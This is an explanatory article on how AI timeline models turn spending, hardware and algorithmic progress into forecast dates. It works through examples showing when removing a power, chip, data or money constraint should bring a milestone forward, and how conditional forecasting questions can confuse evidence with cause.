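# Testing whether energy, data or compute cost sets the date in AI timeline forecasts

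## What is an AI timeline model, and what does it mean for a bottleneck to bind?

An AI timeline model is a set of equations or simulations that estimates when AI will reach a capability the forecaster has chosen, such as the full automation of coding. It turns assumptions about money, hardware and research into a date or a spread of dates.

Forecasts of this kind often include a claim that a shortage of electricity, training data or money for chips will delay the milestone by some years. Modellers can test such a claim by running a model with and without the constraint, keeping every other assumption the same, and comparing the two dates. They call this removal test an ablation. To carry one out, or to judge someone else's, a reader has to know how the model gets from its inputs to a date and at which step the constraint enters.

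### From money to a date

The *Direct approach interactive model*, released in 2023 by the research institute Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing and AI, is one of the simplest published versions of the chain. It forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The calculation starts with spending. Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) on the chips available then. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. In later years, spending grows because investors commit more, and FLOP per dollar grows because chips improve.

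*GATE* (2025), the paper behind a later Epoch model, cites studies in which better algorithms halved the computation needed for the same benchmark result every 9 to 16 months. Software efficiency is the cumulative gain from such improvements since a reference year, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since the reference year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP. GATE also expresses this relation as a price. If a dollar of hardware yields H FLOP per year, and each FLOP is worth S effective FLOP, then a unit of effective compute per year costs 1/(H × S) dollars. New software improves every chip already installed, while new hardware improves only later purchases.

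Forecasters count these changes in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that they can add them instead of multiplying. A tenfold rise in spending, a tenfold rise in FLOP per dollar and a hundredfold rise in software efficiency add up to four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Any other mix that adds up to four gives the same increase.

The last step compares the total with a threshold. Epoch counts transformative AI as achievable in a given year if

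A × I × F > T

where A is the software multiplier, I the investment in the largest training run, F the FLOP that a dollar buys and T the effective compute that the milestone requires. T is the shakiest of the four. Epoch derived it from a scaling law (a formula that relates a model's error to its size and its training data) together with a guess at how much text a human judge would have to read before telling the AI's work from an expert's.

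More recent models often use a benchmark trend in place of such a guess. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from the 15-minute horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached at 80% success. Jurkovic's central guess was that AI would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, about 250 hours, to take over coding. That is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. At the paper's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 45 months from March 2025, ending in December 2028. The paper's simulation is built mainly on this extrapolation, with several adjustments, such as letting AI speed up its own development.

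A trend extrapolated over calendar time has no compute variable, so it contains no compute limit to remove. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) says growth in compute arguably causes the trend. It gives a model in which the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also use compute. A slowdown in compute growth can therefore change the model's forecast.

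### Four models that recur

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model forecasts the date of AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It also forecasts how long AI will take to get there from the point where it can readily do 20% of those tasks. Its inputs include the effective compute that AGI requires (his median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms), how much less the 20% mark requires, and spending on training runs and on hardware and software research. In the model, AI takes over part of this research before it reaches AGI, which speeds up the rest of the research.

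Epoch's GATE, from March 2025, places a similar chain inside a model of the whole economy. Its inputs include the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research spending and the cost of expanding compute quickly. From these it forecasts the share of labour tasks that AI can do, along with output, consumption and investment. An imaginary planner chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time, so the simulation determines spending on compute, which in turn drives progress.

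Lifland and Jurkovic published the AI 2027 timelines model in April 2025 alongside the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and that the company can run in 30 copies per research engineer using 5% of its compute. One version of the model takes the time horizon trend as its main input. The other starts from the date when AI tops out on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the estimated number of months needed to gain each skill still missing.

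The AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to succeed that model. Its coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff. The model has three main inputs. The first is projections of the leading developer's compute and workforce. The second is the time horizon trend, which the modellers use to infer how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The third is estimates of how labour, experiments and skill in choosing experiments combine to improve software.

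### Where the limits come in

Electricity, chips and compute cost all affect the first step of the chain, where money turns into compute. Scarce power limits how many chips can run at once or makes each one more expensive to run. The output of chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers determines how many chips are available to buy. The cost constraint depends on how many FLOP a dollar buys and how much investors are willing to spend.

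Data matters at a later step. If developers run out of useful text or practice tasks, the chips still run, but each extra FLOP adds less capability, so the shortage reduces effective compute. Epoch left data out of GATE. In the AI Futures Model, which has no separate term for data, data implicitly improves in proportion to algorithms.

Many models have no separate term for power or chips. They use a single projected curve for compute that already allows for those limits. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) provides such a curve for the *AI 2027* scenario. He projected that chip efficiency would improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production 1.65-fold, so the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He then calculated how much electricity the projected chips would draw, 62 gigawatts worldwide in 2027, but did not reduce the number of chips to fit the power available. A forecast built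 on this curve therefore has no separate power limit to remove. Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 model treated these limits even more coarsely. For its RE-Bench version, they assumed that the rate of compute scaling would halve from 2029 because investment could not keep rising so fast.

### Binding and slack

Suppose a baker has enough flour for 40 loaves but only enough oven time for 25. Oven time is the binding constraint, since a little more of it would mean more bread. Flour is slack, because adding more would not change output. If the baker buys a much larger oven, output rises only to 40 loaves, because flour now binds.

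Dean's chip projection works the same way. An AI chip needs a silicon wafer, memory, and advanced packaging to join the processor to the memory. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023, so he expected that wafers would not limit chip production through 2027. Packaging and memory were the binding constraints, and he set chip production to grow at their pace. Extra wafers would have added no chips to his forecast for those years. After 2027, he expected wafers to become the binding constraint and slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. Whether a limit binds therefore depends on the year and on how far the other limits have moved.

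Slack of this kind exists only where a product needs several things in fixed proportions. Training compute and software efficiency multiply, so increasing either one always raises effective compute, however scarce the other is. "Bottleneck" therefore has a looser meaning for compute in such a model than for the oven. It means that compute grows slowly, or costs a lot, compared with what the milestone needs. The number of years that doubling compute would save has to be calculated separately, and depends on how fast everything else is growing.

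### Caps, slower growth and higher prices

Modellers write constraints in different ways, and the choice affects what removing one can do. A hard cap is a level that the quantity cannot pass. GATE has one for waste heat, with usable compute equal to

Q / (Q/C + 1)

where Q is the installed stock of compute and C a ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. Epoch based the ceiling on 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth and on the theoretical best efficiency of conventional chips. When Q is far below C the formula returns almost exactly Q, and when the two are equal only half the stock is usable. Dean's projection for the end of 2027, the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, comes to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP per year, nearly eight orders of magnitude under the ceiling. For any forecast about this decade the heat cap is slack. The cap on spending in Epoch's 2023 model is much closer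 to hand: a training run can absorb no more than a certain share of world output, somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% (an 80% interval), and spending that reaches this limit can grow only as fast as the world economy does.

Other constraints slow growth but still allow any level to be reached eventually. The halving from 2029 in the AI 2027 model is one example. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect a similar slowdown. Investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will expand in steps, and larger projects take longer to get from start to product. Epoch's GATE model combines a cap with a slowdown when it models technical ceilings. It multiplies the growth rate of hardware or software efficiency by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude, so progress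 at the halfway point is half as fast as it would otherwise be.

A constraint can also be a higher price, where more compute is available to anyone who will pay. GATE uses a formula in which costs rise faster than the rate of expansion, to reflect the years it takes to build chip factories and their specialised equipment. Epoch judges that the formula's exponent should be above 2. If the exponent is 3 and the other parameter is 1 (values picked here for easy arithmetic), the added compute costs about 10% more per unit than the ordinary price when the world's stock grows by 10% in a year, and about 2.3 times the ordinary price when the stock doubles.

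The same shortage can fit any of these descriptions. A data centre that cannot get a grid connection faces a cap, one that waits three years for a connection faces slower growth, and one that brings in its own gas turbines pays a higher price. A cap can permanently prevent a milestone from being reached if the milestone's threshold lies above the cap. A higher price does so only if buyers refuse to pay it, and a model that fixes spending in advance cannot be used to test whether they would.

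### Why the answer is a spread of dates

Forecasters know some of these inputs poorly. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years, more than four orders of magnitude. Using a single best guess for each input would produce a single date and hide this uncertainty. That date would not reliably fall in the middle of the possible dates either, because the inputs interact.

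Modellers therefore give each input a range of values with probabilities attached, draw one value at random from each range, run the chain and record the date. They repeat this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanies the Full Takeoff Model, summarises 10,000 such draws. Some modellers also link the draws. Lifland and Jurkovic made their estimates for the missing skills tend to be high together or low together, reasoning that if one skill proves hard for AI, the others probably will too.

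The probability of reaching the milestone by a given year is the share of runs that have reached it by then. In Epoch's 2023 model, at its default settings, that share was 57% for 2030, 85% for 2050 and 91% for 2100. A tenth of the runs reached the threshold by 2025 (the 10th percentile), half by 2029 (the median) and nine tenths by 2084 (the 90th percentile). The dates are much more spread out after the median, which is four years after the 10th percentile and 55 years before the 90th. Unlike an average, the median can be calculated without inventing dates for the 9% of runs that had not reached the threshold by 2100, and most forecasters use it as their headline date.

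Random draws also add noise. When Lifland revised the AI 2027 model in May 2025, he measured the effect of each change with 5,000 simulations and warned that the medians were not precise to within a month or two. If removing a constraint moves the median by six weeks with that many simulations, the constraint may have had no effect.

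## When should removing a constraint move the date, and by how much?

Because simulations are noisy, it helps to work out on paper how far removing a constraint should move the date before simulating it. Removing a constraint brings a milestone forward only if the constraint binds before the milestone arrives, the capability depends on what the constraint limits, and no other limit immediately takes its place. If any of these conditions fails, the date doesn't move, even if the shortage is severe.

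In a hypothetical forecast, a milestone is 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute away in January 2027. Software efficiency adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and training compute adds 0.6, for a total of 1.0. The milestone therefore arrives five years later, at the start of 2032 (2032.0 in decimal years).

The next case adds two limits that start in 2030. A power shortage would hold compute growth to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and a chip shortage would hold it to 0.4. Power is the tighter limit, so compute grows at 0.2 orders a year. By January 2030, 3 of the 5 orders needed for the milestone are complete. The last 2 come at 0.6 a year, with 0.2 from compute growth and 0.4 from other sources. They take three years and four months, which puts the milestone at 2033.3.

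### The delay formula

Let R be the orders of magnitude that remain when the limits start to bind, g1 the yearly growth of effective compute without them, and g2 the growth with them. The remaining wait is R/g1 years in one case and R/g2 in the other, so removing the limits saves

R × (1/g2 − 1/g1) years.

In the invented forecast this is 2 × (1/0.6 − 1/1.0) = 1.33 years, or 16 months. The unconstrained forecast reaches the milestone at the start of 2032, when the constrained one is still 0.8 orders short, having covered 4.2. At 0.6 orders a year, covering the remaining 0.8 takes the same 16 months.

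If the milestone arrives before the limits bind, R is zero and removing the limits doesn't change the date. Any milestone that needs 3 orders of magnitude or fewer arrives by January 2030 with or without a power shortage. For milestones that need more, the delay is proportional to R, so the shortage delays a milestone that needs 4 orders by 8 months and one that needs 7 by 32 months.

The growth rates in the formula combine compute and software, so how long a compute limit delays the date depends on how fast software is improving. The two limits together reduce compute growth by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If software grew by 1.4 orders a year from 2030, the last 2 orders would take 15 months with the limits and 12 without them, so removing both would bring the date forward by 3 months. If software stopped improving in 2030, removing both would bring the date forward by 6 years and 8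 months.

All of this assumes that software progress keeps its pace when compute growth slows, which may be wrong, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead models the growth of the time horizon as proportional to the growth of compute, so cutting compute growth to a third also cuts horizon growth to a third. The invented forecast would then slow from 1.0 orders of magnitude a year to 0.33, and the limits would delay the date by four years instead of 16 months. Which figure is closer depends on how well research labour can substitute for scarce compute.

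The paper applies its rule to OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumes that growth then stays at the 2029–2030 rate. A one-month time horizon at 80% reliability then arrives seven years later than in a simple extrapolation of the trend. The delay increases with the length of the horizon, and is greater at 80% reliability than at 50%. The formula predicts this pattern because harder milestones have more orders of magnitude left to cover when the slowdown begins.

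### When another limit takes over

With two limits there are four versions of the invented forecast to run.

| Limits removed | Growth from 2030 (orders a year) | Date | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2033.3 | – |
| Chips only | 0.6 | 2033.3 | 0 |
| Power only | 0.8 | 2032.5 | 10 months |
| Both | 1.0 | 2032.0 | 16 months |

Removing the chip limit alone doesn't move the date, because power still limits compute growth to 0.2. Removing the power limit alone moves the date 10 months earlier, with the chip shortage then limiting growth to 0.4. Removing both moves it 16 months earlier, 6 months more than the two separate effects combined.

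The number of months out of the 16 that are due to power therefore depends on which shortage is removed first. Removing the power shortage first moves the date by 10 months, and then removing the chip shortage moves it by another 6. In the reverse order, removing the chip shortage has no effect, and removing the power shortage moves the date by all 16 months. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages over the possible orders and here attributes 13 months to power and 3 to chips. A government that can fix only one of the two shortages needs the figures for removing each one alone, which are 10 months for power and zero for chips.

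The problem is worse when two limits are tied. If chips also limited compute growth to 0.2, removing either limit alone would not move the date, but removing both would still bring it forward by 16 months. A modeller who tested the limits one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The time saved by removing each limit alone can also add up to more than the time saved by removing all of them. This happens when the limits act on inputs whose growth adds together. Suppose chips are plentiful, power holds compute growth to 0.2 from 2030, and a shortage of researchers holds software growth to 0.2 as well. The milestone then arrives in 2035.0. Removing the power limit alone saves 30 months and removing the research limit alone saves 20, but removing both saves only 36. A given gain in growth saves more time when growth is slow, so removing either limit saves less time once the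 other is gone.

A teaching calculator from Stanford sets the growth of usable compute equal to the slowest of four inputs, which by default are chip production (45% a year), network capacity (35%), memory bandwidth (28%) and energy (15%). Raising energy growth to 50% lifts compute growth only to 28%, because memory bandwidth becomes the limit. Raising chip production above 80% has no effect at the default settings because energy is already the bottleneck, although the instructions tell users to expect the bottleneck to shift to energy. The page describes the calculator as a toy and notes that the inputs are not independent, since more chips need more energy.

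Taking the slowest growth rate also assumes that every input is fully used from the start. An input with spare capacity can grow slowly for years before it becomes a constraint. Suppose that in January 2027 there is enough power for 16 times the compute in use, a margin of 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the power supply grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and compute by 0.6, the margin shrinks by 0.4 a year and runs out in January 2030. A modeller needs this calculation as well as the growth rates, because it gives the date from which R is counted.

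### Shadow prices

In linear programming, a constraint's shadow price is how much the best achievable result would improve with one more unit of the limited resource. Linear programming finds how to get the most of something, such as profit, out of limited resources when doubling an activity doubles both its yield and what it uses up. UCSD's *Linear Programming Notes VI* explain that every such problem has a partner problem built from the same data, with one variable for each constraint. Solving the partner problem gives the shadow prices.

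The baker has flour for 40 loaves and oven time for 25. If each loaf earns £1 in profit, oven time for one more loaf is worth £1, which is its shadow price. More flour is worth nothing because some is already left over. A McGraw Hill textbook supplement calls a resource like this, with a marginal value of zero, a "free good".

The general rule is complementary slackness. For every constraint in the best plan,

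shadow price × unused amount = 0.

If some of a resource is left over, its price must be zero. UNAM's *Complementary Slackness* adds that the price can also be zero when none is left over. This can happen when two constraints tie. If the baker had exactly enough flour and oven time for 25 loaves, he would use up both, and more of either one alone would bring him nothing.

A forecast also has shadow prices, measured in time. In the invented forecast, raising the power limit from 0.20 to 0.21 orders a year brings the milestone forward by 20 days, while raising the chip limit by the same amount does not move it. Removing the power limit saves only 10 months, although raising it to 0.60 takes forty such steps, which would save more than two years at 20 days each. The saving is smaller partly because each step saves less than the one before, and the step from 0.39 to 0.40 saves only 12 days. The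 other reason is that the chip limit starts to bind at 0.40, and from that point the shadow price of power is zero.

In linear programming, a constraint's shadow price stays constant until a different constraint becomes the limiting one, and students on a Caseine course learn to calculate the range over which it holds. Forecast dates don't change linearly as a constraint is relaxed, so a forecast's shadow price changes even within that range.

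A sensitivity analysis that changes each input by 1% measures shadow prices, or how much the date moves when a constraint is relaxed slightly. A removal test measures how far the date moves when the constraint is removed entirely, so the two can rank constraints differently. In the invented forecast, chips have a shadow price of zero, but once the power shortage is solved, solving the chip shortage too would bring the date forward by 6 months.

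### The effect on a spread of dates

So far the invented forecast has had a single known requirement. Suppose instead that any requirement between 1 and 7 orders of magnitude is equally likely, and the growth rates and limits are unchanged.

| | Requirement (orders) | Date with both limits | Date without them | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.6 | 2028.6 | 2028.6 | 0 |
| Median | 4.0 | 2031.7 | 2031.0 | 8 months |
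| 90th percentile | 6.4 | 2035.7 | 2033.4 | 2.3 years |

A third of the possible requirements are 3 orders of magnitude or fewer, and removing the limits does not change the dates for those. The other dates move earlier, and the latest ones move the most, so the limits mainly delay the late end of the forecast. Removing them shortens the average wait by 11 months, more than it shifts the median, and raises the chance of reaching the milestone by the start of 2032 from 53% to 67%.

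A forecaster who reports only the median can miss the effect. If the requirement were somewhere between 1 and 5 orders of magnitude, the median would be 2030.0 with or without the limits, but the 90th percentile would move by 13 months.

If a modeller calculates the median only from runs that reach the milestone by a cut-off date, removing a constraint may make the median later. This can happen in the earlier example, where requirements range from 1 to 7 orders of magnitude, if the modeller discards every run that has not reached the milestone by the start of 2033. With the limits in place, the runs that need up to 4.8 orders remain, and their median date is 2029.9. Without the limits, the runs that need up to 6 orders remain, and their median date is 2030.5. The median is seven months later, although no run has become slower, because removing the limits adds runs that reach the milestone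 shortly before the cut-off. The comparison is reliable only if the median covers all runs, including those that never reach the milestone.

### Removing a limit and learning that it is absent

Comparing the median date of the runs in which the limits did not bind with the overall median can overstate the effect of removing the limits. In the invented forecast, those runs are the ones that need 3 orders or fewer, and their median date is 2029.0, two years and eight months before the overall median. Removing the limits moves the median by only 8 months. The selected runs are early mostly because they need little compute, which is also why the limits never affected them.

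It is easy to make the same mistake with news about the real world. Cheap power in 2031 could mean that suppliers had built a lot of it, or that AI companies wanted less of it than people expected. Suppose the milestone needs 5 orders again. If demand for AI is strong, power runs short from 2030 and the milestone arrives in 2033.3, as before. If demand is weak, investors let compute grow by only 0.1 orders a year from 2030, power stays cheap, and the milestone arrives in 2034.0. Someone who learns only that power is cheap should therefore infer that demand is weak and expect the milestone eight months later than if demand were strong. If they instead learn that a new technology will provide unlimited power whatever the demand, they should expect the milestone ten months earlier than before in the strong-demand case and at the same time as before in the weak-demand case.

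P(A|B) is the chance of A given that someone observes B, and P(A|do(B)) is the chance of A given that someone brings B about. A removal test estimates P(A|do(B)). *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* argues that bets on "A if B" reveal only P(A|B), which can differ from P(A|do(B)) even when B comes before A and influences it.

Low power prices tend to suggest that demand for AI is weak, while high chip production tends to suggest that it is strong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and gives the semiconductor production step a probability of 46%, conditional on other steps. A reader objected that the steps are correlated, and the reply was that they are, and that the unconditional probability of the chip expansion is "much, much lower". On that view, a chip boom is partly a result of successful AI, so years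 with plentiful chips would look good for AI even if extra chips did little to speed it up.

Sometimes a forecaster wants the observed version. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) forecast how much AI progress would accelerate, given various hypothetical evaluation results. They were judging what a high test score would imply as evidence of what AI can do, since the score itself would not cause an acceleration. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues likewise looked for questions whose answers would most change people's views about AI risk. A question can meet that standard even if forcing its answer one way would have no effect on the risk.

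### Reading and wording conditional questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus has published twelve forecasters' estimates of when AI would be able to develop AI software. The forecasters gave 13 July 2028 if the US restricted compute before 2026 and 10 April 2027 if it did not, a difference of 15 months.

A restriction would not necessarily cause a 15-month delay. A government might restrict compute because AI was advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters who expected this would have assumed faster progress under a restriction, so the delay it caused would be longer than 15 months. Or the restriction might come with other rules for AI developers, and scarce compute would then account for only part of the 15 months. The outcome won't show how long the delay would have been either. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition comes true.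 The US did not restrict compute in time, so Metaculus annulled the 2028 forecast.

In another pair of conditional questions on Metaculus, 52 forecasters gave a 30% chance that the US would restrict compute capacity before 2050 if AI matched human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if it did not. These figures imply that learning of a restriction should double the odds that AI matches humans by 2040, so someone who began at 50% should move to 67%. The forecasters probably expected powerful AI to provoke restrictions, since hardly anyone thinks that restricting compute speeds AI up. The question allows for this order because a restriction in the 2040s would count.

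Putting the condition before the outcome prevents that kind of reversal. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, recommends this but warns that something else may still cause both the condition and the outcome. In Dynomight's example, a company's new owner hates the chief executive and also means to ruin the company. If the owner dismissed the chief executive, the share price would fall afterwards, but not because of the dismissal. Dynomight's more reliable remedy is to decide at random whether the condition comes true.

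The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of using markets to guide decisions, thinks the problem is manageable. In the Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker knows something that market prices do not reflect. Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* explains that the problem arises when new information arrives after the market sets a price but before someone decides. An organisation can avoid this by letting its decision-makers trade and by deciding as soon as the price is known. Neither remedy is usually available for questions about compute limits. A government that restricts compute in 2029 will know how AI has progressed up to then, but the forecasters will have answered years earlier.

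Researchers can't randomly assign national power supplies, but a forecasting question can attribute a change in a constraint to a cause unrelated to AI. *Long list of AI questions* includes one that comes fairly close. The question is how much lower FLOP per dollar would be one, two, five and ten years after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, "relative to a no invasion scenario". This wording specifies an effect and places the outcome after the event, but the cause may not be entirely unrelated to AI, because a forecaster might think an invasion is more likely in a world of fierce competition over AI.

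A question about the power limit could read: "Suppose that in January 2030 an unforeseen invention, unrelated to demand for AI, gives every data centre as much power as it wants at today's price. Chip production stays on the path you now expect. In what year would AI reach the milestone with the invention, and in what year without it?" Forecasters don't have to account for companies preparing for the invention, because it is unforeseen. They also learn nothing from it about how well AI is doing, since it is unrelated to demand. The sentence about chips ensures that only the power limit is removed. Without that sentence, forecasters would also have to consider how chipmakers could respond.

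Surveys have asked AI specialists less detailed questions about removing constraints. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences how much progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing resources. This removes the limits on chips, power and money together, so the answers don't show the effect of each one. The answers are also speeds, which need converting into dates. The survey's median forecast was 25 years until AI had a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of human tasks. A respondent who shared that forecast and thought unlimited compute would double the pace was in effect forecasting 12.5 years if compute were unlimited.

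*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how much of the previous decade's AI progress would have been lost with half as much of each of five inputs, considered separately: research effort, falling computing costs, work on datasets, funding, and better algorithms. They thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have lost the most progress, though the answers were fairly similar across inputs. A loss of 30% would mean the decade's progress took about 14 years instead of 10. But the inputs overlap, because funding pays for both researchers and computers. The survey's organisers also suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%.

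The same survey asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at every task. The median was 34 years among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. Changing the form of the question alone moved the answer by 17 years, so both halves of a conditional question have to take the same form.

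## Which limit would stop compute growth first: power, chips or money?

Removing a power limit allows more compute growth only until the next limit takes over, so a modeller has to know how far apart the limits are. Power, chips and money are measured in different units, but *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an August 2024 forecast by Epoch AI, put the physical limits on a common scale by estimating the largest training run that each would allow in 2030.

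The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest runs would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

### From gigawatts and chips to FLOP

Epoch AI estimated the on-trend run's power needs from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip draws about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts (MW). The on-trend run, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would use 5,000 times as much compute. But by 2030 chips should be four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic should double efficiency again, and runs should last three times as long. The power requirement therefore rises only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts (GW).

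US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would give them 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would use 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might control a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, or about 8 GW. Each step is uncertain, so the 80% interval for that run's power was 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

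The interval is so wide partly because AI gets the capacity left over after other uses. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, only about 11 GW would be left for AI, compared with about 59 GW at 20% a year. The ceiling comes from growth forecasts by utilities and analysts, not from a physical limit, and Epoch AI conservatively assumed that nobody would build faster. Utilities plan for the demand they expect, so the ceiling partly reflects how much power they thought customers would want.

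The bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, as in Dean's projection. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. It also expected one developer to own between 10% and 40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of its share for training. In the median case, a single training run could use chips with the combined computing power of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

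Latency sets a much higher ceiling. A model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one before starting the next. Each batch takes a minimum time because signals have to pass between chips at every layer, and larger models have more layers. This limits a nine-month run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, provided developers can enlarge the batches as models grow. The low end of that range is 15 times the compute of the on-trend run.

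| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP, 80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

Epoch AI also estimated a ceiling for data, the most uncertain of the four. It concluded that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would likely be the first limit reached, followed by chips. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range for power across several sites, and training compute would reach it in 2030 if it kept growing fourfold a year. On this central estimate, removing the power limit would not affect milestones reached before 2030. At the bottom of the range, compute would reach the limit in 2028.

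The median chip ceiling is about 4.5 times the middle of the power range, a gap of 0.65 orders of magnitude. If unlimited power became available in 2030, training compute could grow at its previous rate for another 13 months before it reached that chip ceiling, and somewhat longer if chip production kept expanding. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. If the two ranges are treated as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that chips are the tighter limit. The chance is lower if power and chip production tend to grow together, as they do in the forecast.

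### What money would buy

The ranking leaves out money. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion, but did not try to determine whether anyone would pay that much.

By that estimate, each dollar of hardware at 2030 prices would yield about 10¹⁸ FLOP in a three-month run. A $50 billion cluster would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well short of the central power estimate. Money would therefore limit compute before power does, unless a developer spends around $200 billion on hardware for one run, or about half that if the run lasts twice as long.

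Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, calls investment the largest uncertainty about training compute and considers the technical obstacles surmountable until 2030. Its case for continued investment is that the largest AI developers' revenues had been growing two- to threefold a year and, on that trend, would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to match the cost of the hardware. Developers' and chipmakers' spending plans also fit the trend until 2028. If capabilities stalled, however, companies might cut spending on training and concentrate on running their existing models.

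Even when investors are willing to pay, they may have to wait. Epoch AI's article on lead times estimates how long a project takes from plan to product at each scale of investment.

| Main constraint | Developer's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
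| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although another passage in the article implies eight months, or possibly four. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. That pace leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 after adjusting for lead times.

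Construction time explains less than half of the five-year delay. A trillion-dollar cluster is 1.8 orders of magnitude larger than $15 billion of compute, so its lead time would be about 1.8 years longer. The rest of the delay builds up because investors wait for returns between expansions. It would shrink if they stopped waiting, for instance because benchmarks had become good predictors of revenue. Builders can also finish faster than the typical one to two years, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

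### The trend in the largest machines

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, power 2.0-fold and hardware cost 1.9-fold. Colossus, the largest machine in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 MW of power.

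If these trends continue, the largest machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it could complete about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months. This is close to the extrapolation from training runs, but the agreement is only limited reassurance because both extrapolations extend the growth of the same industry over many of the same years.

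Pilz and colleagues concluded that power would probably be the main constraint, because 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no known industrial site used several gigawatts. They expected the 2 million chips to be between 1% and 27% of a year's production by 2030. The $200 billion was on the scale of investments that companies had already announced, such as OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate project over four years.

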